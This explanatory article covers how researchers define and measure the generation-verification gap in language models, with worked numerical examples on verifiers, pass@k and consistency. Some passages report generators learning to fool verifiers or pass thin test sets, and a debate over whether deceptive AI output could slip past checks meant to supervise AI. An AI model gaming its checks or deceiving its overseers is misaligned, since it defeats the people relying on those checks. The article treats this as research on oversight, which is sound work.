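# Defining and Measuring the Generation-Verification Gap in Language Models

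## Producing an answer and checking one

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a language model produces correct answers and how well a model, or some other checker, recognises them. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by making these predictions one after another. The same model can produce answers and check them. For example, it must produce "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but only has to answer yes or no when asked whether Paris is the capital. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), the source of this example, reports that models are often more accurate on the yes-or-no version. Researchers use the same name for several formulas, and the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how they measure it.

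### One question, many samples

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave school arithmetic problems to language models at OpenAI. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the model has to work out how much Jeff gets. Brad gets 20 dollars and Jeff gets 80. The models' answers included 80, 100 and 400.

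The generator is the model that produces candidate answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to a setting called the temperature. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give essentially the same text. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random using the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature T between 0 and 1, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability towards the more probable tokens. For example, at temperature 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling and about 0.69 and 0.31 after it.

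One unlucky draw early in a solution can change the final number. Ten runs on Jeff's problem might give 80 six times, 400 three times and 100 once. Each run is a sample, and a checker can improve the result by choosing among samples only if they vary. If every run returned 400, choosing carefully would not help. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this variation a condition for any improvement through filtering. They sampled 128 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.7.

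A verifier accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer without seeing the answer key, which is the reference the experimenter uses to decide whether an answer is correct. Here the answer key is the number 80; in a programming task it may be a suite of tests. A good verifier should reject an answer of 400, because Jeff cannot receive more money than there is to divide. But in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, the smaller of two verifiers gave its top score, out of 100 candidates, to a solution that ended in 400, while the larger one ranked a solution that ended in 80 first. The experimenter needs the answer key to score either choice.

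The key usually covers only the final number, so a solution that reaches 80 through faulty reasoning counts as correct. A correct solution may also count as wrong if its format is unexpected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this weakness in the usual practice of extracting a final answer and comparing it with the reference.

### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in reliability. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic. Passing is close to conclusive evidence that the proof is correct, though only for the statement as formalised. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. A trained reward model is a neural network that learns to score answers from examples of good and bad ones. A prompted model is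 an ordinary language model instructed to judge answers. Song and colleagues tried several such instructions. One version used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" as the score, another had the model write out its reasoning before giving a mark, and a third had it compare answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

The same test suite may be the verifier in one study, where it helps to choose the answer, and the answer key in another, where it only grades the choice afterwards.

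*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances should track the truth, it should take far less computation to run than producing a candidate, and it should keep working when someone trains a generator to pass its checks. The paper finds that only formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games, meet all three. It argues that human raters, reward models and prompted models all fail under enough optimisation pressure. This may overrate program execution, since a generator can learn to pass a thin set of tests without solving the task. There is early evidence that optimisation pressure can make trained verifiers fail. When Cobbe and colleagues had their smaller verifier choose from more candidates, results improved up to about 400 per problem and then got worse. They attributed the decline to the wider search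 finding more wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

### Why checking might be easier

A Sudoku is usually easier to check than to solve. Solving one means trying digits against several constraints at once and backing out of dead ends, while checking a finished grid only means confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses this example in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Jeff's 80 dollars is a smaller example. A checker can confirm that 80 is four times 20 and that the two add up to 100 without setting up the equation.

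Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. Roughly, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most specialists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but not quick to find. A proof would concern how the work grows as problems get larger, so it would not establish how often a particular language model is right about school arithmetic.

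Memory is another reason why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. People often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled unaided, and psychologists have long studied recall and recognition as partly separate abilities. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the design of language models widens the difference. A model gives a verdict by choosing between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", but it writes a free answer by choosing each token from its whole vocabulary, and it can go wrong at every step. Having so few options also makes raw verification scores misleading, because random guessing gets about half of balanced true-or-false questions right.

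People can also make answers easy to check by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. Most benchmarks (standard test sets for models) work this way. Someone still has to do that work, and being able to check answers easily with a key or test cases is not evidence that a verifier would do well without them.

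### Why it might not be

Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again. Other tasks are harder to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing the diet would take years.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made a more general objection to the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He argues that people who make this claim tend to have NP problems in mind, and since NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, their reasoning is circular. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, for instance by writing a program that prints a word and stops, but no general procedure can determine whether any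 given program halts.

One reply was that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches high. A builder can make a twelve-inch pile, while an inspector who receives a pile barely above six inches needs precise instruments and a definition of "high". But the inspector can ask for a taller pile, just as a customer who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose halting is in doubt. On this view, everyday experience is the better guide: reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with far less effort than it took to commit.

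Wentworth answered that sending work back helps only when the work looks doubtful. A producer who is trying to deceive will look for work that seems fine but isn't, and the checker has to be ready for anything such a producer might submit. Reviewing papers seems easy, he argued, because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The other side replied that finding a security hole in a large program may be very hard, but confirming it is usually easy once someone points to it, and AI systems could do the pointing. The disagreement thus comes down to two different checks, since confirming that no serious flaw remains is a much larger job than confirming a flaw someone else has found. A helper that finds flaws does the larger job only if it finds all the ones that matter.

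In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about AI to Christiano's belief, as Wentworth describes it, that checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work to others, including alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth doubts that checking is easy, writing that close inspection of almost any keyboard or refrigerator will reveal faults the buyer never noticed. Such faults are evidence against checking being easy, but much weaker evidence against its being easier than producing, since a buyer who misses a refrigerator's faults would be unlikely to build a better one. An experiment on language models can test whether checking is easier than producing, but only for the tasks, producers and checkers it includes.

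### Three classes of gap

The examples so far mix memory, calculation and judgement. Davidson and colleagues separate them into three classes, which differ in what the verifier has to judge and how well researchers can establish the truth.

A factual gap is the difference between a model's ability to recall a fact, such as the capital of France, and its ability to recognize it. The three authors chose factual gaps for their experiments with invented facts because the answers are objectively right or wrong, and a researcher can in principle trace both abilities to particular sentences in the training data.

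In a computational gap, the hard part is finding a solution, as with the Sudoku. Outcomes are again easy to score, but the origin of a model's ability to reason is hard to trace because it seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples. The paper describes generating a solution as provably harder than checking one for many problems of this class. That claim is too strong for problems in NP, because whether P equals NP is still an open question.

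An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognizing quality and being able to produce it. A reader can admire Shakespeare's prose without being able to write anything like it, and models have also preferred writing by stronger models that they could not match. These judgements have no answer key like the one for Jeff's 80 dollars, so the measured gap depends on whose preferences are treated as correct.

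### Why the measurement matters

Developers use verification to improve models without new human answers. A model writes many candidates, judges them itself and then trains on the ones it accepted. If 60 of 100 candidates are correct and the model accepts half of them at random, about 60 per cent of the accepted ones will be correct, so the filter adds nothing. The method needs a filter that raises that share. In tests by Song and colleagues, the smallest models could solve some of the problems but gained nothing from filtering under nearly every way of judging. Measuring the gap matters just as much to people who hope to supervise AI systems by checking their work, especially work that people could not do themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike builds on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a model that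 writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find its subtle bugs, but they could more easily judge a bug that a second model had pointed out. If the principle fails for some kind of work, approval from a human or an AI checker gives little assurance about that work.

### Early measurements

Cobbe and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a verifier can improve a model's accuracy. They trained a generator on about 7,500 school math problems, drew 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer matched the key. They then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions at temperature 0.7, and the system returned the one with the highest score. The baseline was a single answer at temperature 0 from a model without a verifier. The verifier did not help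 when there was little training data, but with the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter baseline. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size, though the smaller system had 100 attempts at each problem and the larger model had one.

A year later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three abilities: producing an answer, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and writing a critique that explains what is wrong. To put these on one scale, they measured production by the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, they used the model's own yes-or-no judgement to pick the better of two answers. For critique, they picked between the answers based on how serious a flaw human labellers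 judged each critique to have identified. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, but they also used artificial tasks such as addition.

Answers picked by discrimination were better than the average answer on every task the models could do at all. Critiques did worse than discrimination on the summaries and a logic puzzle, but better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Where critiques did worse, the authors think models may be detecting flaws that they do not put into words, which would seriously limit supervision through critiques. They also mention a less interesting possibility, that a model might recognise a careless human writer by style and mark the summary down without finding a flaw. The model's critiques did help people find flaws that another labeller had deliberately hidden in summaries, raising the detection rate from 27 to 45 per cent. The paper credits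 Alex Gray with coining "generator-discriminator gap", an earlier term related to "generation-verification gap".

Trained verifiers have since moved from arithmetic to full mathematical proofs, which may have no final number to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) observes that models writing proofs in ordinary language lacked a generation-verification gap, and that this held back further improvement. To create this gap, its developers trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and used its feedback to train the generator. As the new proofs became harder to judge, they spent more computation on checking so that the verifier could improve as well.

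## Different quantities that share one name

Suppose a generator has a pass@1 of 0.40 on every question in a test, meaning that a single sampled answer is correct 40 per cent of the time. A verifier accepts 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers to a question, on average 40 are correct and 60 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 32 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Researchers use the name "generation-verification gap" for several different subtractions, so the gap for this pair can correctly be reported as +0.24, +0.35 or −0.15. Two of the definitions give +0.35, for unrelated reasons.

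### Verification gain

Song and colleagues define the gap as the improvement that comes from filtering. Their generator f gives each possible answer a probability, and J(f) is the average score of its answers, which is the same as pass@1 if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The verifier g rates every answer, and a rule w turns these ratings, written û_g, into weights. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling the results to add up to one, produces a new distribution of answers, f[w(û_g)]. The gap is the difference between the new average score and the old one:

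gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The simplest rule gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. In the example, 32 of the 50 accepted answers are correct, so the verifier's precision is 0.64 and the gap is 0.64 − 0.40 = +0.24. Another rule makes the weights grow exponentially with the rating, which corresponds to a common form of reinforcement learning. Under either rule, the quantity measures what the verifier adds to the generator, so "verification gain" is a clearer name for it.

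Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, derive nearly the same quantity differently. They consider drawing answers, with no limit on attempts, until the verifier accepts one. The probability that the accepted answer is correct is then the verifier's precision, so they subtract the generator's accuracy from the precision and call the result "verifier gain". They tested the formula on 144 pairings of generators and verifiers with a limit of ten attempts, keeping the last answer if the verifier had rejected them all. It predicted the actual improvement, and was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. Ten attempts are plenty in the example, where the verifier accepts half of all answers and would reject ten in a row only about once in a thousand times, but a stricter verifier would need more.

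The two definitions can disagree when some questions are harder than others, because Song and colleagues average over questions, while Lu and colleagues define the verifier's rates over a whole dataset. Suppose the generator is right 80 per cent of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half, so pass@1 is still 0.40. The verifier still accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers to an easy question, it accepts 64 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, a precision of 0.91. Out of 100 answers to an impossible question, it accepts 30 wrong ones, a precision of zero. Averaging the two precisions gives 0.46, a gain of 0.06 over pass@1. Pooling the answers gives 64 correct out of 100 accepted, a gain of 0.24 as before. Someone who takes the first accepted answer to each question gets the smaller improvement, because resampling never produces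 a correct answer to an impossible question.

The same subtraction works for answers that vary in quality instead of being right or wrong. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) apply it to short stories in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They compare the expected quality of a single story with the quality of the one a model picks as the best of N of its own, and say there is a gap if the pick is better for some N. In their experiment, a model compared its stories in pairs and picked the one with the most wins, and GPT-5.2, a stronger model, judged the results. The picks beat the baseline more than half the time from N = 2 upwards. The win rate grew with N and was higher for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

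A win rate measures how often the pick is better, whereas the definition concerns how much better it is. And because GPT-5.2 replaces an answer key, the result shows only that two models have similar preferences, not that the stories are good. Better evidence comes from a later step, in which the researchers trained the smaller model on its own judgements, using a list of criteria that grew during training. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

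### Relative gain

Song and colleagues also report a relative gap because an accurate generator has little room to improve. In their example, a generator that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most 0.01. They divide the gain on each question by 1 minus the generator's accuracy on that question, then average over questions. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 0.40 to 0.64, the relative gain is 0.24 divided by 0.60, or 0.40, which means that filtering removes 40 per cent of the errors.

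One of the paper's main findings depends on which measure is used. Song and colleagues found that relative gain grew with the computation spent on training a model, at least for some ways of verifying, but they found no such trend in absolute gain. In one experiment, models from the Qwen-1.5 family scored their own solutions to school arithmetic problems from 1 to 10 and kept those rated 8 or higher. Between the 7-billion-parameter model and the 72-billion-parameter one, the absolute gain rose from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and the relative gain rose from 5.5 to 15.0 per cent.

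Part of this growth could come from better generators rather than better verifiers. In the worked example, if the acceptance rates stay at 0.80 and 0.30 while pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.99, the relative gain rises from 0.40 to 0.62 with the same verifier. This effect is probably too small to explain the Qwen result, where the measured relative gain nearly tripled. The smaller model's accuracy was 53 per cent and the larger one's was 75 per cent. If all questions were equally hard, that difference alone could raise the relative gain by at most two fifths.

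When averaged over questions, the relative gain can have the opposite sign from the absolute gain. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had an absolute gain of +0.04 percentage points and a relative gain of −0.61 per cent. Both numbers are close to zero, but an invented example with two questions shows how the signs can differ. On the first question, filtering lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80. The absolute gain is −0.10, and the relative gain is −1.00 because accuracy could have risen by only 0.10. On the second, filtering raises accuracy from 0.10 to 0.30, a relative gain of 0.22. The average absolute gain is +0.05, and the average relative gain is −0.39. The relative gain is also undefined for any question that the generator always gets right, because the formula would divide by zero.

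### Selection shortfall

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as pass@k minus verified success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, which is the best result that any choice among the samples could achieve. Verified success is the probability that the chosen answer is correct. The gap is therefore the selection shortfall, the share of questions for which the generator produced a correct answer but the system chose a wrong one.

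In the worked example, all eight samples are wrong with probability 0.60⁸, or 0.017, so pass@8 is 0.983. Suppose the system returns the first answer that the verifier accepts, and fails if the verifier rejects all eight. The verifier rejects all eight with probability 0.50⁸, or 0.004, so verified success is 0.996 × 0.64, or about 0.637, and the shortfall is about 0.35. Further sampling would not reduce the shortfall, which approaches 0.36 as pass@k approaches 1 and verified success approaches 0.64.

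If the verifier were perfect, accepting every correct answer and no wrong ones, precision would be 1, so the gain from filtering would rise from 0.24 to 0.60 and the shortfall would drop to zero. The same improvement would more than double the gap as Song and colleagues define it and close the gap as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it. Because the definitions differ, *DeepSeekMath-V2* could treat the lack of a gap as an obstacle to progress while other researchers tried to shrink one.

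The two quantities are linked by simple arithmetic. If both use the same verified success, then

verification gain + selection shortfall = pass@k − pass@1

With eight samples and the original verifier, the gain is 0.237 and the shortfall is 0.346. They add up to 0.583, the difference between 0.40 and 0.983. This total is fixed for a given generator and number of samples, so any increase in the gain from a better verifier reduces the shortfall by the same amount.

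The results of Saad-Falcon and colleagues follow this pattern closely. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The average pass@1 was 68.4 per cent and the average pass@100 was 91.9 per cent, a difference of 23.5 points. Choosing answers with a single highly ranked reward model gave 72.7 per cent, a gain of 4.3 points over pass@1 and a shortfall of 19.2 from pass@100. The researchers then combined 33 verifiers (reward models and prompted judges) in a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to the verifiers it estimates to be more reliable. It bases these estimates mostly on how the verifiers' verdicts agree and differ, using correct labels for only about 1 per cent of the test questions. Weaver reached 87.7 per cent, a gain of 19.3 points and a shortfall of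 4.2, nearly the reverse of the single reward model's figures.

The gain and the shortfall can both rise when something other than the verifier changes. In the worked example, going from two samples to eight raises the gain from 0.08 to 0.24 and the shortfall from 0.16 to 0.35, because the extra samples give the verifier more correct answers to find or miss. Both can also be larger on one task than on another. With Weaver, the gain was 15.4 points on competition mathematics and 29.2 on difficult science questions, while the shortfall was 5.2 points on the mathematics and 8.9 on the science questions. A developer needs to know the gain to decide whether to use a particular verifier, but the shortfall is more useful for deciding whether to build a better one, since it is the most that better selection from the same samples could add.

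### Accuracy difference

Gain and shortfall both describe a system that samples answers and then chooses one. Davidson and colleagues mainly consider a different situation, in which a user either asks a model for a fact or proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. Their measure of generation is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, averaged over facts, which is the same as pass@1. Their measure of verification depends on how often users propose something wrong. If that happens with probability α, then

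verification utility = (1 − α) × (share of correct proposals accepted) + α × (share of wrong proposals rejected)

When half of the proposals are wrong, a verifier's accuracy equals its balanced accuracy. The verifier in the worked example accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. Subtracting the pass@1 of 0.40 gives an accuracy difference of +0.35.

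Random guessing would score 0.50 on this test, so Davidson and colleagues also subtract the score a verifier could get by always giving the more common verdict, which is the larger of α and 1 − α. This lowers the verification score to 0.25 and the accuracy difference to −0.15. The correction is larger when most proposals are right. If users are wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the same verifier has a utility of 0.79, which is less than the 0.90 a program would score by accepting every proposal.

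With this correction, a perfect verifier facing equal numbers of right and wrong proposals scores 0.50, while a perfect generator still scores 1. Any model that answers more than half of the questions correctly will therefore have a negative difference, however well it verifies. One remedy is to rescale the corrected score so that a perfect verifier scores 1. The verifier in the example would then score 0.50 and the difference would be +0.10, so the sign of the gap depends on how one corrects for guessing.

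Real measurements have the same problem. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for 50 per cent of basketball games played around 2013. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. The accuracy difference is +0.34 without a correction, −0.16 after subtracting chance and +0.18 with the corrected score stretched. The paper also calculates that if two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, a model asked about each proposal separately will accept only the right one about 70 per cent of the time and only the wrong one 2.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. Verification is therefore clearly useful for settling a dispute, even though the difference is negative after subtracting chance.

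Davidson and colleagues also give a version for a model that judges its own answers. The proportion of wrong candidates is then the model's error rate, 0.60 in the example. The verifier's accuracy is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.74, and subtracting pass@1 leaves +0.34. Davidson and colleagues connect this difference with the improvement from choosing among several samples, but in the example, filtering yields an improvement of only 0.24. Each wrong answer that the verifier rejects raises the formula's result, but rejecting a wrong answer does not by itself produce a right one.

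An accuracy difference can also be large because a model is bad at producing answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares how well models write and judge mathematical proofs, using the same number of problems (31) for each task. Across nine of the models, scores for writing proofs ranged from 62 down to 30, while overall scores for judging them were all around 60. The difference between the two scores would be almost zero for the model that was best at writing proofs and about 30 points for the one that was worst, although both were similarly good at judging them. Overall, skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to skill at judging them, with a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means that both skills rank the models identically. Skill at writing proofs was much more closely related to the ability to reject invalid ones, with a correlation of 0.78.

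### Generator-validator consistency

Every measure so far requires an answer key or a judge that stands in for one, but researchers can measure a model's consistency, meaning whether it agrees with itself, without either. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. ("Validator" here means verifier.) The simplest measure of consistency is the share of its own answers that a model accepts. If the generator and the verifier in the worked example are the same model, it accepts 50 of its 100 answers, so its consistency is 0.50.

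This measure favours models that accept too much. A model that accepts everything scores 1.00, while a perfect verifier accepts only the 40 correct answers and scores 0.40, less than the flawed verifier. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding randomness, so that a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50 per cent. In arithmetic, for example, they randomly ask the model for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, and count it as consistent if its later verdict matches the request. When the model must choose between two options, such as which of two texts is funnier, they shuffle the order.

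Suppose the model in the example always gives a wrong answer when asked for one, and rejects 70 per cent of these wrong answers. Its consistency is then the average of 0.50 and 0.70, or 0.60. A perfect verifier would raise it to 0.70. The remaining 0.30 comes from the generator's mistakes, because a perfect verifier rejects wrong answers that the generator offered as correct. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 was consistent 76 per cent of the time and Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, 60 per cent.

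A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it answers 400 to the problem about Jeff's share of 100 dollars and then accepts 400 as correct, it is perfectly consistent but has made two mistakes. Li and colleagues recognise this, and they also checked accuracy when they trained Alpaca-30B on cases where its answers and verdicts agreed. After three rounds, average consistency over six tasks reached 94 per cent, and accuracy had generally improved too. One exception was a task that required the model to change a single number in an equation so that it produced a given total. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on this task rose from 82 to 97 per cent, while the generator's accuracy fell from 63 to 48 per cent. One possible reason is that the validator had to check only the arithmetic, not whether the generator had changed just one number.

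In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard, under which a model's two sets of judgements should agree on all candidate answers, including those it is unlikely to give. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, rated "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

They compare log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. For the generator, p is the probability of the first token of the candidate answer. For the validator, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of "yes" tokens to that of "no" tokens. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores over all question-answer pairs. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

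The acceptance rates in the worked example do not determine this correlation. Suppose the generator answers Jeff's problem with 80 at a probability of 0.40, 400 at 0.35 and 100 at 0.25. The verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for the correct answer and 0.30 for each wrong one. The correlation is 0.74. If the generator's errors shift towards one answer, so that 400 has a probability of 0.55 and 100 only 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.33, but pass@1, the gain and the shortfall stay the same. If the verifier's probability of "yes" now matches the generator's probability for every answer, the correlation rises to 1, and the model gives 400 a higher probability than 80 both as generator and as verifier.

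Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models so that their validators would rank answers in the same order as their generators. The correlation between the two rankings rose by an average of 0.32. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as mild, but it was not mild for Gemma-2-2B on a set of trivia questions. There the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, while the share of correct answers that ranked among the generator's top hundred fell from 89 to 45 per cent, and the share that the validator accepted fell from 64 to 40 per cent. Llama models given the same training kept most of their accuracy as generators on this task. Consistency is useful for finding out whether the way a person phrases a question changes the model's answer, but Gemma became more consistent while getting worse at both generating and validating answers.

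### Three hard cases

The definitions differ most at the extremes. The table below gives each quantity for the worked example, for the same generator with a perfect verifier, and for three harder cases. One harder case has a generator that is correct 99 per cent of the time and a verifier that still accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Another pairs the original generator with a verifier that accepts everything, and the third pairs a generator that is never correct with a perfect verifier.

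| Quantity | Worked example | Perfect verifier | Generator at 99% | Verifier accepts everything | Generator never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification gain from filtering | +0.24 | +0.60 | +0.006 | 0 | undefined |
| Relative gain | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0 | undefined |
| Selection shortfall, eight samples | 0.35 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Accuracy difference | +0.35 | +0.60 | −0.24 | +0.10 | +1.00 |
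| Accuracy difference after subtracting chance | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.74 | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Share of own answers accepted | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Consistency with random requests | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the generator at 99 per cent, the absolute gain is tiny and the accuracy difference is strongly negative, but the verifier is still useful. About 100 of 10,000 unfiltered answers would be wrong, compared with 38 of 10,000 accepted ones. Where errors have serious consequences, this reduction may justify the extra checking. The figure of 38 depends on the verifier still rejecting 70 per cent of wrong answers, which is optimistic. Song and colleagues expect the few errors of a very accurate generator to be subtle. If the verifier accepted those errors as often as correct answers, the gain would be zero.

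A verifier that accepts everything produces zero gain. The uncorrected accuracy difference is still +0.10, because accepting everything gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the generator is right only 40 per cent of the time. A study that reported only this difference would find a gap in favour of verification even though the verifier had checked nothing. The simple measure of consistency is even more misleading, because this verifier gets a perfect score on it.

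Davidson and colleagues observed a case close to the generator that is never correct. They trained models on invented facts and found a stage at which the models verified the facts well above chance but could hardly produce them. The accuracy difference is large here, and the ability it measures is useful to someone who already has a candidate answer, but not to a developer who wants to train the model on its own filtered answers. A perfect verifier would reject every sample, leaving no accepted answers to train on or to calculate a gain from. The selection shortfall would be zero, its best possible value, but only because the generator produced no correct answers for the verifier to miss.

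## One attempt against many: pass@1 and pass@k

Verification gain is measured from pass@1, and selection shortfall is the distance from verified success up to pass@k. The worked examples so far gave the generator a known success rate. In an experiment the rate is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@1 and pass@k from a limited set of samples. The number of samples and the sampling temperature can change the gap they report.

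### Estimating pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 handwritten programming problems and used unit tests to check its answers. To estimate pass@k, they drew n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how often a random group of k of those answers would include a correct one. Measuring pass@5 by drawing only five answers to each problem and counting the problems with at least one success would give noisier results, because each problem would contribute only a single yes or no.

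There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) of these groups contain only wrong answers. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Suppose a generator writes ten answers, of which two are correct, and k is 5. There are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

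Chen and colleagues show that treating the observed success rate of 0.2 as the true one, and calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, underestimates pass@5 on average. If the true rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67, but a batch of ten answers will not always contain exactly two correct ones. Averaged over all possible batches, this shortcut gives 0.59 and the formula above gives 0.67. About one batch in nine contains no correct answer, and both methods then give zero. The formula's estimates for the other batches are high enough to offset these zeros, but the shortcut's are not. A study that uses the shortcut will therefore tend to understate the selection shortfall.

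The formula needs at least k samples per question. With exactly k, the estimate for each question can only be 0 or 1, so it is noisy again. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing between 2k and 4k samples, based on a calculation of the worst-case error.

### Two meanings of pass@1

Some papers measure pass@1 by greedy decoding, which means generating one answer per question at temperature 0. Others sample several answers at a higher temperature and report the average share that are correct, which is what the formula gives when k is 1.

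Averaged sampling and greedy decoding can give considerably different pass@1 scores. Suppose a generator answers one question correctly 60 per cent of the time. On another, it is correct 30 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70 per cent. Averaged sampling gives a pass@1 of 0.45. Greedy decoding will probably get the first question right and the second wrong, for a score of 0.50, although choosing the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable final answer. If a verifier brings accuracy to 0.55, its gain is 0.10 over the sampled baseline but only 0.05 over the greedy one.

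Greedy scores are easier to reproduce than sampled ones, although *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that this requires the same model, prompt, settings and numerical environment. They are also unaffected by changes that only make a model more confident, because rescaling the temperature never changes which token is most probable. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports greedy pass@1 partly for this reason. A sampled score can rise just because training has had the same effect as lowering the temperature.

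Averaged sampling is the better baseline for measuring what a verifier adds, though, because it measures accuracy on the same answers the verifier chooses from. With a greedy baseline, the gain also includes the effect of switching from greedy decoding to sampling. In the example, sampling one answer without a verifier would already count as a "gain" of −0.05.

Pass@1 and pass@k also depend on the sampling temperature. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied answers help. A study that computes both numbers from answers sampled at 0.8 will therefore compare its verifier with a pass@1 below the model's best. A developer deciding whether to pay for a hundred samples and a verifier also needs a comparison with the best pass@1.

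### Why the shortfall depends on k

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best of k samples. They compared this oracle with a selector that had no access to the tests and chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, the selector solved 44.5 per cent, 6.8 points more than with one sample, and the oracle solved 77.5 per cent, 33.0 points more than the selector.

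A shortfall of this size may result as much from using 100 attempts as from the selector. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest is to add one to every number in a list, and the hardest is to reverse a simple scrambling of text. Suppose the verifier from the earlier worked example, which accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, checks programs for these three problems. The system returns the first program the verifier accepts, and fails if the verifier accepts none.

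| Samples per problem | pass@k | Verified success | Selection shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

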